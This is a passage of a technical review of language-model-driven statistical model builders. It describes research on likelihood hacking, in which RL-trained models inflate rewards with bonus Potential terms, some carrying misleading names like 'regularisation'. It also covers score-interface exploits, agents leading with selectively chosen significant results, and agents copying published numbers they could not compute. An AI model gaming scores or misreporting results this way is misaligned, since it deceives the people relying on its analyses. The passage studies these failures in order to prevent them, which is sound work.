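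Mixing discrete and continuous distributions causes a related problem. A contributor to another Stan forum thread, *Comparing Gaussian, gamma, and lognormal versions of regression model*, points out that probabilities and probability densities are not directly comparable. A Poisson model gives a count of 3 a probability of at most one, but a normal distribution centered on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives it a density of about 40. The contributor also says that scores from different continuous distributions are comparable, which is right as long as they all describe the same response in the same units.

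The units problem also affects language models, because different models divide text into tokens of different lengths. Loss per token is not comparable between a vocabulary that averages 2.4 bytes per token and one that averages 3.7. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyzes an OpenAI contest that dealt with this by dividing the total log loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every entry.

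### What a language model found during training

To see whether a builder would find such exploits, Karwowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small language model with four billion parameters, to write PyMC programs. The data for each task were three flips of a coin with a random bias. Each training step worked like this:

1. The language model received five tasks and wrote 160 programs for each, about 800 in total.
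2. A separate routine ran each program and estimated its log marginal likelihood on the three flips. This was the reward.
3. The training made programs more likely if they had beaten the average for their task, and less likely if they had fallen short.

The reward used the same flips the task supplied, so this tested for inflated scores, not prediction. An honest program can't score above 0, because three flips can't have a probability above one. A program that hard-coded the right answer would only reach 0. With a uniform prior on the bias, an honest program scores −1.39 for three heads and −2.48 for two heads and a tail.

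Three flips have only eight possible results, so the researchers could check the sum directly by running a program on all eight. They did this every five steps for a sample of five to ten programs, and flagged a program if the log of its sum was more than 0.05 from zero. By step 5, they had flagged one of the eight programs they checked in each of the two runs. The highest rewards were between +7 and +20, and the training code cut off anything above +20.

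| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs that ran | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with a free-standing bonus or penalty term | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the +20 limit | 5 | 12 |

Every program with a reward above +3 used Potential, the PyMC command for adding an arbitrary term to the log probability. One added a constant 9.21, which multiplies the reported likelihood by about 10,000. Its reward was +8.39, so without the bonus it would have scored an ordinary −0.82. Another added 10 when the estimated probability of heads was close to one half and subtracted 1,000 otherwise. A third scored the coin flips twice, but the second scoring added exactly zero, and its entire gain came from a bonus.

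Some of the bonus terms had reassuring names. A term labelled "regularisation" grew very large as the probability of heads approached one half, and one labelled "bias_prior" grew as that probability approached zero. Karwowski and colleagues describe this as camouflage. Such names can mislead a reader whatever their cause, but they are weak evidence that the language model was hiding anything. Regularisation terms are common in ordinary statistical code, usually as penalties, and a sign error is enough to turn a penalty into a bonus.

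### How much of this was learned

Exploits appeared so early that training can't have taught the language model much about them. One of the exploits in the paper, with a reward of +7.62, comes from step 0. The researchers also collected 1,400 programs from seven language models without this training, and an automatic classifier flagged 11 of them, or 0.8%. At that rate, a batch of 800 would already contain about six. The instructions listed Potential among the allowed commands, which made it easy to try.

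Training may have made exploits more common. In the two runs, 4.6% and 3.6% of working programs used Potential. The comparison with the 0.8% is rough because some uses of Potential are harmless, and the 0.8% comes from different language models and a different counting method.

Clear exploits stayed rare. Of the 34,564 programs that ran, 106 (0.3%) had a reward above zero. This count misses exploits that produce believable scores. One program added a bonus of 1.39 that depended only on the number of flips, but its reward was −0.51. Another calculated the probability of heads from the flips themselves, so its prediction always matched the data. In exact arithmetic, it would assign a probability of one to each of the eight possible results, for a total of 8 and a reward of 0. Across six runs without safeguards, including some not described above, the check on all eight results flagged 11 of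 961 sampled programs (1.1%).

Even if programs that inflate their score are rare, a builder that keeps its highest-scoring program is likely to select one if it tries enough candidates. In these runs, a program with a positive reward scored higher than every honest one. If 0.3% of independent attempts produce such a program, a search over 20 candidates will include at least one about 6% of the time, and a search over 800 about 91% of the time. These percentages are predictions from the measured rate, which would differ for other language models and instructions.

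Exploits could also spread from one program to the next. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that most of the contest's participants used coding agents, and that when an entry broke the guidelines and got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea. OpenAI does not say that any of these entries inflated their probabilities. But builders such as BoxLM show the language model the best programs so far, so if one of them were an exploit, the next round would probably contain variations on it.

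### Three rules that keep the total at one

Karwowski and colleagues propose preventing the problem by restricting the language in which the builder writes. They define a small probabilistic language with three rules:

- The program scores each data point exactly once, and can't use it for anything else until it has done so.
- The program can't add arbitrary terms to the log probability.
- The program can't add densities together without weights. Ordinary mixtures, whose weights add up to one, are allowed.

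The first rule prevents a program from counting a data point twice, skipping it, or using it to predict itself. Once the program has scored a data point, it can use the value freely, for example to predict the next measurement in a series.

They prove that every program that follows these rules has a total of exactly one, for every setting of its inputs. With two data points, the reason is short. The program can only report a product of the form q(y₁) · q(y₂ | y₁), where each factor is a proper distribution. So

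∫∫ q(y₁) q(y₂ | y₁) dy₂ dy₁ = ∫ q(y₁) dy₁ = 1

The inner integral, over y₂, is 1 for every y₁, which leaves only the integral over y₁. The argument would fail if a bonus term or a second scoring of y₁ added an extra factor to the product. The full proof applies the same reasoning to each way of building a program from smaller parts. For example, if a program chooses between two branches, both must score the same data points, and the total is a weighted average of two totals that each equal 1.

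For programs like these, raising the expected score on new data is the same as lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictions from the true distribution. This also requires the true distribution to have a density, which real data often lack because recorded measurements are usually rounded. If an instrument reports one decimal place, a program could predict a mixture of extremely narrow spikes at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. With a standard deviation of 0.0001 for each spike, the program would gain about 6 units per data point over a smooth model with the same shape, on both training and held-out data. Its predicted density would still integrate to one. Karwowski and colleagues don't report a program that did this, so it is only a prediction. A scorer could prevent it by using the probability of the rounding interval instead of the density at a point.

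### Checking real programs

The formal language is too small for practical work, so the team built two checkers for existing languages and tried a language model as a judge.

SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before it runs. It rejects a model that contains Potential terms or custom densities, or that doesn't attach its observations to the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a hand-picked set and accepted the one honest program in the test. Among 37,339 programs from training, it rejected all 116 that had a positive reward. These are good results for exploits that use Potential, as nearly all of the high-scoring programs did. But the program that calculated the probability of heads from the flips contains no bonus or custom density, and it doesn't clearly meet any of the three criteria for rejection. The team also points out that Python code can alter a model while it runs, so no checker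 of this kind can be complete. One honest program is too few to estimate how often SafePyMC would reject sound models.

SafeStan checks the text of a Stan program against a stricter version of the formal rules, which is meant to ensure that the likelihood of any program passing the full check totals one over all possible data. The researchers tried a lighter version on 4,800 PyMC programs during 12 steps of training. They translated the programs into Stan and penalized those that failed the check. Only eight failed, and five of these were false alarms caused by the word "Potential" in a comment. The other three contained forbidden score terms, choices that depended on unscored data, or both. A program that could not be translated would have kept its reward, but every working program in this run could be translated.

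The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, read 9,203 working programs from another 12-step run and classified five as likelihood hacking. The training code penalized a program only if the judge's confidence was at least 0.8, so two of the five kept their rewards. One of the penalized programs had a bonus term named "data_structure". The judge can recognize an exploit that no rule anticipated, but its verdict is not a proof, and nobody measured how many exploits it missed in the whole set.

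The check on all eight results found no failures among 638 programs sampled from three runs that used a judge or SafeStan, compared with 11 among 961 programs from runs that used neither. Finding none would have been very unlikely if the true rate had been the same. But so few programs received a penalty that the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

Summing over every possible data set is the most direct check, but it soon becomes impractical because even thirty coin flips have about a billion possible results. For continuous data, a script can instead take one new data point at a time and integrate the program's predictive density over that point's possible values. This takes much less computation, and the team used it in a later experiment on regression.

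### What the rules exclude

To estimate how many useful models SafeStan would rule out, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 different Stan models from textbooks, tutorials, talks and public databases, and asked a language model to translate each one into SafeStan. Of these, 315 needed no changes and 406 needed only mechanical edits such as reordering lines. They ran both versions of these 721 models to confirm that the results matched. In total, 62% of the collection was compatible, ranging from 49% to 88% depending on the source. They did not check the language model's classification of the other 442 in this way, so some of those may also be compatible.

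The most common obstacle, in 164 models, was a flat prior spread evenly over an infinite range. Such a prior doesn't add up to one, so the marginal likelihood has no meaningful value, although the posterior may still be good. Replacing it with a very wide proper prior would solve this. Another 40 models were mixtures, which Stan users normally write as arbitrary score terms because the language has no built-in mixture command. With proper priors and a mixture command, the projected figure rises to 925 models, or 79.5%. Most of the rest have specialised likelihoods, such as those for survival times or for animals that researchers catch, mark and release.

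Mixtures matter more to automated builders than 40 models out of 1,163 would suggest. The zero-inflated model of library loans and AutoStan's model for outliers are both mixtures, and the usual Stan code for either would fail the check. A builder limited to SafeStan as it stands would therefore lose two of the most common responses to a failed predictive check. Banning flat priors is necessary only if the score is the marginal likelihood, because a score on held-out data is well defined as long as the posterior is proper.

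### Why withheld test data does not help

Withholding test data prevents a builder from fitting particular data points, but a program can inflate the total without any knowledge of the data. In the formula above, the expected score includes log M whatever the true distribution is, so a program that inflates its score on old data can do the same on new data.

The regression experiment shows this happening. The team trained a larger language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, to write Stan programs with a single slope. The reward was the average log predictive density of eight held-out points:

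log Z(training data and the new point) − log Z(training data)

This score blocks the simplest exploit, a constant bonus, which multiplies both values of Z by the same amount and cancels out. However, a bonus that grows with every data point remains in the score. One program left out the normal distribution and added up the squared errors, so worse predictions earned a higher score. Its reward was 1,841.57, while the average was −2.86.

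The experiment shows that a builder can inflate a held-out score, but not that rewarding the score reliably produces a builder that does so. Some of the instructions contained examples with unnormalised score terms, and one presented scoring the response twice as a "compact high-score pattern". The share of exploits did not clearly rise during the run. The language model mostly settled on a few ordinary programs, and the team could not get the training to make the exploits habitual.

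### AutoStan's scoring interface

AutoStan has the same weakness in a simpler form, because the agent's own program supplies the log densities used to compute its NLPD. The agent can't open the test data, but the evaluation script passes the test responses to that program, along with the training data and the test predictors. The program must return a list called log_lik with one log density per test point, and Dürr gives the agent complete freedom over the rest.

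A program could therefore abuse this interface in several ways:

- It could return 100 for every test point, which would give an NLPD of −100.
- It could use each test response as its own prediction. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the NLPD would be about −6.
- It could include the test responses in the fit. The densities would then be genuine, but the test would no longer be a test.

An innocent mistake could also inflate the score. If the agent wrote out the formula for a normal density by hand and forgot the constant 1/√(2π), the NLPD would fall by 0.92, more than the largest real improvement in any of AutoStan's runs (0.84). A checker that examined only the statements defining the posterior would miss the error, because Stan calculates log_lik in a separate block of the program.

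Dürr reports no abuse of this interface, and the published scores support this. In the five runs on simulated data, the final NLPD was never more than 0.003 below the oracle's. Any of the exploits above that return false densities would have pushed it far lower. The football data have no oracle, but their scores changed by only 0.02 over the run. The risk is a prediction about what a builder could do under this design, perhaps over longer runs or after being trained on the score.

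Dürr did guard against the problem when he compared AutoStan with TabPFN, a neural network that predicts from tables of data without fitting a separate model. TabPFN's built-in density function returns the probability in each interval of a grid without converting it to a density. Dürr instead calculated the density from the probability that TabPFN gave to a small interval around each test response.

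The same principle would protect AutoStan. The script should give the program only the training data and the test predictors, and calculate the score itself after the program has finished. The program could return the parameters of a standard distribution for each test point and posterior draw, and the script would use a trusted library to calculate the density of the true response. This limits the builder to distributions that the script supports, but the list can be short, since every revision that AutoStan kept used a normal, Student's t or Poisson distribution, or a mixture of two normals.

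For unusual likelihoods, the program could return simulated responses instead. Any finite list of simulations is a proper distribution, since each one carries an equal share of the probability, so there is no total to inflate. The script can score the list with the continuous ranked probability score, which Dürr mentions as an alternative to the NLPD:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the true response, X and X′ are independent simulated responses, and a lower score is better. The first term, the average distance from the truth, penalizes inaccurate predictions, and the second keeps the score from favoring predictions that are too narrow. The script still has to compute the score in the original units, because dividing everything by 10 would also divide the score by 10. The CRPS is less sensitive than a log score to events that a model wrongly gives almost no probability, such as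 the member who borrowed 22 books, so a builder that used it would need a separate check on extreme values.

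## Builders that choose their own checks and report the results

A builder can't inflate its scores if a trusted script computes them all, but it may still decide which analysis to run, which check to apply and which result to put at the top of its report. If it looks at the data before deciding, the result depends on the data twice, first through the choice and then through the calculation. The result can then be misleading even if every calculation is correct and the builder discloses everything it did. Statisticians call the problem of drawing valid conclusions after such a choice *selective inference*.

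### Choosing and testing with the same data

If there is no real effect and an analyst fixes the test in advance, the p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of data sets.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, use a small example to show how a choice changes this. An agent can report analysis A or analysis B. If A's p-value is p, the agent reports A with probability 1 − p and otherwise reports B, so it mildly prefers A when A looks good. Overall it reports A half the time. Among the data sets on which it reports A, the probability that the p-value is at most u is

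∫₀ᵘ (1 − t) dt ÷ ½ = 2u − u²

For u = 0.05 this is 0.0975. The false-alarm rate has almost doubled, although the test itself is exactly right.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

To measure the effect in real agents, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. Each trial had nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of them. The agent was told to report "one compelling, defensible finding", explain its choice and discuss how exploratory it was. A codebook fixed the general method, but the agent chose the outcome, the follow-up date, any subgroup and the control variables.

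| Agent | Reports led by a result with p ≤ 0.05 | Of these, applied a correction for multiple tests | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Said in the opening that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 58% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 100% | 25% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 100% | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 96% | 10% | 54% |

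Statistically sound tests can produce rates this high if an agent runs enough of them. Eighteen independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 60% of the time even when there is no effect, and subgroups add many more chances. The agents typically reported running between 90 and 378 tests. In a related set of runs, Gunsilius and colleagues reran an agent's chosen analyses on fresh data with no effect. The false-alarm rate was between 4.1% and 5.9%, close to the expected 5%. The error came entirely from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data.

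### Why the agents' own corrections did not repair this

Most of the agents corrected for the number of tests they ran, usually with a Bonferroni correction or the related Holm correction. Both multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests. After a few hundred tests, that would make most of these findings non-significant, so a reader who got as far as the corrected figure would often have been warned. But the agents never returned the corrected p-value as the finding. More than half of the Claude models' significant reports said in the opening that the finding fails, so they were less misleading than the first column of the table suggests.

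The corrections also lack a sound basis, because the agents counted only the tests they ran. A Bonferroni correction is valid if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might have reported on any data set. Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate this with the data that the economists David Card and Alan Krueger collected from 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the result was no longer statistically significant. When it repeated the task on random parts of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and it reported 129 different analyses in all. The list of 26 was therefore too short for a valid correction. Correcting for even 38 tests would have raised the p-value to 1.

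An agent's verdict could also depend on whether it corrected for multiple tests. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect on employment, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 trials and made no correction in the other nine. It detected the effect in 30 of the 49 trials. With a correction based on how it actually chose the analysis, it would have detected the effect in 39.

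### Resetting and replaying the agent

Nobody can write down the rule by which a language model chooses an analysis. But an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it did. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly the choice depended on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full data. It saves a program that runs only its chosen analysis, and states the model and the hypothesis tested. Call the p-value p.
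2. A script draws many random subsamples of the data, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants, and runs the saved program on each. A subsample is favorable if its p-value is no larger than p.
3. The agent, reset to its original state, receives one subsample with the original instructions and does the whole task again. This happens for some favorable subsamples and some of the others.
4. After each replay, the agent states its new analysis and then compares it with the original one to decide whether they match.
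5. Let a₁ be the share of matches among favorable subsamples and a₀ the share among the others. The corrected p-value is

p_corrected = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of at most p with probability p. The corrected p-value is the probability of a p-value that small among the data sets on which the agent would choose this analysis. If the choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same.

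For example, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state from 154,921 people in 46 countries. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and, in its reasoning, called this a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then led with the result on support for the unemployed (p = 0.0123) because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result looked at least this good as it was overall, a ratio that Gunsilius and colleagues call the *selection multiplier*. Correcting for this selection raises the p-value to about 0.030.

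The subsamples contain no repeated observations, because an agent might notice duplicates and change its behavior. In early trials, agents noticed when the codebook gave a different sample size from the data, and spent time trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then changed the sample size in the codebook for each replay.

### What the correction assumes

The method does not require a theory of how agents search, but it does make several other assumptions:

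- The instructions don't depend on the data, and no person steers the agent partway through.
- The chosen test would be valid if someone had fixed it in advance.
- The agent describes its analysis truthfully and judges matches correctly.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. This excludes time series.
- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough for the replays to count it.
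- The selection multiplier is about the same on a subsample as on the full data.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. If a rival outcome has a real effect that is three standard errors from zero in the full data, the effect would be only about one standard error from zero in a tenth of the data, so the agent would face a different choice. More replays would measure the multiplier on subsamples more precisely, but they can't correct for this difference. In the immigration example, 65% of reruns on the full data (13 of 20) led with the original analysis, compared with 16% of replays on favorable subsamples. That gap alone doesn't violate the assumption, because the method allows the overall rate to change as long as the multiplier does not. The subsamples also contained 16 of the 46 countries, while the mathematical guarantee is for subsamples that are a very small part of the data.

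### Results of the correction

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials and on data from three published studies. For two of the studies, they shuffled who had received the treatment, and for the third they added an imaginary treatment, so the true effect was zero in all three. They counted a finding as significant only if an upper confidence limit for the corrected p-value was below 0.05.

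| Data | Significant by the agent's p-value | Significant after replay | Significant by a test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no effect | 98% | 5.1% | |
| Published studies, no effect | 97% | 5.9% | |
| Simulated, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removes almost all of the excess false alarms and still detects most large effects. For smaller effects, it has much less power than a test fixed in advance, partly because the agent sometimes chose an outcome that the programme did not affect. In 19 of 99 simulated trials without an effect, the correction gave no estimate because none of 640 replays chose the original analysis.

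In another experiment, GPT-6-Luna had to follow known rules, so the researchers could work out the right correction. Under one rule, it had to report a named regression if that was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative. The replays raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.366, close to the exact figure of 0.350. However, the exact figure also came from subsamples, so this test does not show whether the multiplier applies to the full data.

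Asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" in the fast-food data, GPT-6-Luna reported that the higher minimum wage had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. The corrected p-value was 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052. Language-model reviewers judged 99.5% of the replayed analyses methodologically sound. Yet the agents were 2 to 12.6 times as likely to choose a particular measure of employment, or to include or leave out differences between restaurant chains, when that option gave the smallest p-value. A reviewer who saw only one finished analysis could not have detected this pattern.

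Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the same data. It did not lead with the most compelling result in 97% of replays, and it chose its original analysis about 90% of the time whether or not the subsample was favorable. Its p-value needed no correction. However, the same model led with a significant result in 74 of the 100 trials without an effect, so good behavior on one task is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

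The correction takes computing time. The simulated trials used 240 to 640 replays each, the immigration analysis 1,000 and the fast-food analysis about 3,000. Running a saved program is much faster than having the agent choose an analysis, which took up to 157,000 times as long in some experiments. Using a small pilot batch to decide how many favorable subsamples to replay cut the number of replays needed by a factor of three to five.

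### Could replay correct a model check?

Gunsilius and colleagues did not apply their method to posterior predictive checks or log scores, so extending it to them is an inference, but the reasoning behind it applies. Suppose a wrong model would pass a check on 30% of new data sets, and a builder chooses that model on 40% of the data sets where it passes and 5% of those where it fails. By the same formula, the model passes on 77% of the data sets where the builder chooses it. Replays could reveal that the builder's choice depends on the check's result.

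Correcting for it would be harder. The method assumes that, when there is no effect, a fixed test's p-value has the same distribution at every sample size. Posterior predictive p-values often don't meet this assumption, even for a true model. A wrong model also usually becomes less likely to pass as the data set grows, so a pass rate measured on a tenth of the data would be too high. Replay also can't detect patching. If a builder has added a parameter for the share of zeros, the check on that share gives a p-value near 0.5 on every subsample, and the small remaining differences contain no information about the model. The multiplier would be close to 1 even though the pass is worthless.

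The best candidate is probably a test of whether a revised model predicts a large test set better than the old one by more than noise would explain. Even with this test, the builder would have to produce the same revision repeatedly, which is unlikely if it can write any program. Small data sets are another obstacle, since holding out a tenth of a study with twelve hospitals leaves about one hospital for testing.

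The replays would also be expensive. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a median cost per model-building run of $0.60 for Codex and $4.19 for Claude Code. At those prices, 640 replays would cost about $380 to $2,700 for each model a builder reports.

### Prompts that did and did not move the agents

Other studies found agents much harder to sway. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three prompts.

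The first prompt was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support and who favored tougher immigration laws. The second prompt changed some of the agents' methods but hardly changed the results. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Claude Code concluded in favor of the hypothesis in 5 runs, up from 2, and Codex did so in 4, up from 3, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

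The third prompt told the agent to try other defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Under this prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 under the neutral prompt. Codex supported it in 5 runs, compared with 3. Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its conclusions. The share of estimates that were negative and significant rose from 19% to 26%.

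The difference was mostly in how Claude Code turned many estimates into one verdict. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included a rule for this, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to show a significant negative effect, and it quoted such a rule in 10 of its conclusions. Under the third prompt, only 8 plans had a rule, and it quoted one in only 2 conclusions. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis. Someone who compared only the estimates would have missed most of the difference. A model builder that runs several checks and decides afterwards which ones matter has the same freedom in reaching its verdict.

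Some prompts that changed older models' results may also have less effect on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), by Miao, Pritchard and Zou, in which agents took on views for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. Gunsilius and colleagues also cite *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a February 2026 working paper by Asher and colleagues, as a study of how sensitive agents are to prompts.

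The results are consistent with each other if assigning a model an opinion influences it less than asking it for a favorable result. GPT-6-Luna ignored its assigned views, but when the prompt asked for something compelling, it led with a significant result in 97 of 99 trials where no effect existed. The task also matters, because a model testing a fixed hypothesis has fewer results to choose from than one asked for any finding. Telling an automated builder to keep revising until a score improves or a check passes is a request for a favorable result, so the studies of assigned opinions offer little reassurance about such a builder.

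### Optimizing one of two metrics

He et al. tested what happens when an agent knows which measure will count. Their data came from 28 sessions of an online game in which 209 players made words from letters and could ask their neighbors for more letters. One task was to predict each player's next action, and the other was to build a simulator of whole sessions. Each task had two metrics, and the prompt told the agent to optimize one, but the researchers computed both on sessions the agent had never seen. They also varied the agent, the reasoning effort, the amount of training data and the sessions held back, which gave 144 combinations with one run each.

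On each of the four metrics, runs that optimized that metric did better than runs that optimized the other one. He and colleagues conclude that gains on the target can come with weaker performance elsewhere.

The gap was largest for a metric that covers only the rare actions, meaning anything other than staying idle. It measures how far the model's probability for the true action exceeds that action's overall frequency, relative to that frequency. Because the metric ignores idle moments, it doesn't penalize a model for never predicting them. Suppose each of the three rare actions makes up 2% of the data. A model that always gives each of them a probability of one third would score (0.333 − 0.02) / 0.02, or about 15.7, where zero means no improvement. Its predictions would use no information about the players, and it would do no better than chance on the other metric, which measures how well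 a model ranks the true action above the others. He and colleagues don't report that an agent did this, but the example shows why a model can do well on one metric without doing well on the other.

One metric on the simulation task compared real and simulated games by how much each word differed from the player's previous word. Some agents built simulators that targeted this feature directly. Those simulators had a median distance from the real data of about 0.16, compared with 0.63 for simulators based on templates or replayed behavior. Targeting the feature resembles adding a parameter for the share of zeros, although a simulator built this way could also be good in other respects.

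More reasoning effort produced longer programs and higher costs, but no reliable improvement in the metric that the agent was optimizing.

### When the builder's own validation misses the error

The agents also estimated how well their models would score. On the prediction task, they were overconfident in only one of 72 runs. Overconfidence was common on the simulation task, affecting 83% of Claude Code's runs that aimed to match summaries of each player's behavior and about half of Codex's. Greater effort did not reduce it.

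The worst case was a Claude Code run at maximum effort that cost $15.37. The agent's own validation gave its simulator a strong score. He et al. then ran the simulator 900 times on held-back sessions, and only one simulated session obeyed the rules of the game. The simulator had ignored how many copies of each letter a player had. Three other simulators also broke the rules too often to keep, with 40% to 90% of their sessions valid, and in each case the agent's own checks had missed the mistake.

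The agent probably missed this either because it built the same misunderstanding into its validation or because it validated only the metric it was optimizing, which illegal words could still match. More validation of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

A separate critic helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the builder's. Suppose 10% of a builder's models contain a serious error and a critic catches 80% of errors. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the builder's mistakes, 2% of the models still contain an undetected error. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the critic shares and never catches, 6% do. These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments above measured how many errors a builder and a critic share. Shared errors are plausible when both are the same language model. Even CriticAL, which leaves the significance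 tests to an ordinary script, depends on a language model to propose the right features to test.

A critic may also defer to what the builder reports. The closest evidence comes from *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Ten of the 221 tasks lacked some of the necessary material, so the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Without the published paper, both agents recognized this every time. When they had the paper, Claude Code was right only 63% of the time and Codex 90%. When they were wrong, they tended to copy the paper's number instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it.

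The researchers then added an instruction to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. Codex fell to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%, slightly above its result with the paper alone, so most of the harm to its accuracy seems to have come from seeing the published results. These percentages are rough because there were only ten such tasks, each repeated three times. Access to the paper also slightly improved accuracy across all the tasks, because it helped the agents understand what the code was meant to do.

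A critic that reads a builder's report is in a similar position to these agents, although nobody in this study tested critics of statistical models. A sensible precaution is to show the critic the task and the program but not the results. Gunsilius and colleagues did this when language models reviewed the fast-food analyses. They removed the estimates, p-values and code comments, and had a model from a different company audit the first reviewer's verdicts. These steps reduce deference and may reduce shared mistakes, but two language models can still misread an ambiguous description in the same way. In the study by He and colleagues, a program caught the faulty simulators by applying the rules of the game to every simulated session, whatever the agent had reported.

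## Checks withheld from the builder

A builder can't revise a model to satisfy a check it has no information about. Whoever sets up the search can withhold some of the data, some of the test statistics, or whole conditions, such as new groups, a later period or a new experiment. Each of these prevents a different way of getting a false pass.

Testing on withheld data catches models that were selected because they fit noise in the original data, since that luck doesn't carry over to new data. It doesn't catch patches, which are changes made to fix a specific failed diagnostic. For example, if a builder has added a parameter for the share of zeros, the model will also match the share of zeros in new data from the same source.

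Withheld test statistics prevent patching, because a builder can't deliberately add a component for a feature that nobody has mentioned. A script can compute them on the data used for the fit, so no data has to be held out. But statistics computed this way give only partial protection against selection on noise, because a quirk of one data set can make a wrong model do well on both the builder's score and the withheld statistic.

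Testing a model under conditions withheld from the builder protects against choices that fit the old data by luck, and often against patches, which are components that only reproduce a feature of that data. A patch may correspond to nothing in the process that produced the data, and its predictions tend to go wrong when conditions change.

| Withheld from the builder | Selection on noise | Patching | Corrupting the score |
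|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Test statistics | Partly blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Conditions | Blocked | Often blocked | Not blocked |

Every row has the same entry in the last column because a program that inflates its likelihood can do so on any data. Predictive checks are less vulnerable to this than log scores because they use simulated data rather than the densities the program reports.

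### Holdout predictive checks

A holdout predictive check is a posterior predictive check that compares the model with new data. Applied to an automated builder, the procedure in *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism*, by Moran, Blei and Ranganath, would work like this:

1. A script splits the data at random into y_obs, which the builder can use freely, and y_new, which it never sees.
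2. The builder revises its model and fits the final version to y_obs.
3. The script simulates data sets r from the fitted model, as in an ordinary check, but of the same size as y_new.
4. The p-value is the share of simulations in which T(r) is at least T(y_new).

In symbols,

p = ∫ Pr(T(r) ≥ T(y_new) | θ) π(θ | y_obs) dθ

For the normal model with known variance σ², the ordinary check on the sample mean always returned 0.5. If each part of the data has n observations, the holdout version returns

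p = 1 − Φ( (ȳ_new − ȳ_obs) / √(2σ²/n) )

When the model is right, the difference between the two means has variance 2σ²/n, so the p-value is uniform. Suppose half the observations are near −10 and half near 10, but the model assumes σ² = 1. The two means differ by about ten times as much as the model predicts, and a two-sided check at the 5% level rejects the model about 84% of the time.

Moran and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the p-value is uniformly distributed for a correct model whenever the test statistic is roughly normal. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at the chosen level, even for statistics that a model matches automatically once it is fitted.

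Two experiments compared how well the ordinary check and the holdout check detect a wrong model. In the first, two hidden factors generated six measured features, two of them along curves, but the fitted model allowed only straight lines. The ordinary check rejected this model 12.6% of the time and the holdout check 63.2%. The second experiment fitted topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics, to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. The ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 up to 1,000 topics. The holdout check inferred each document's topics from half its words and used the other half for the comparison. It began to reject the models beyond 200 topics, when they were overfitting.

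The check did not reject models with too few topics. Moran and colleagues explain that an oversimplified model can spread its predictions so widely that real data don't stand out. They also acknowledge that splitting the data can reduce power, and that the check can't use a statistic that needs all the observations at once. Because the p-value also depends on the split, a builder that could redraw the split might do so until its model passed. The script should therefore draw it once, before the search begins.

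### Single and divided split checks

Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently proposed the same check, which they call a single split predictive check. They also worked out its power. If the model's expected value for T differs from the true one, the probability of rejection tends to 1 as the data grow. If the two values agree, the probability of rejection in a two-sided check at the 5% level tends to

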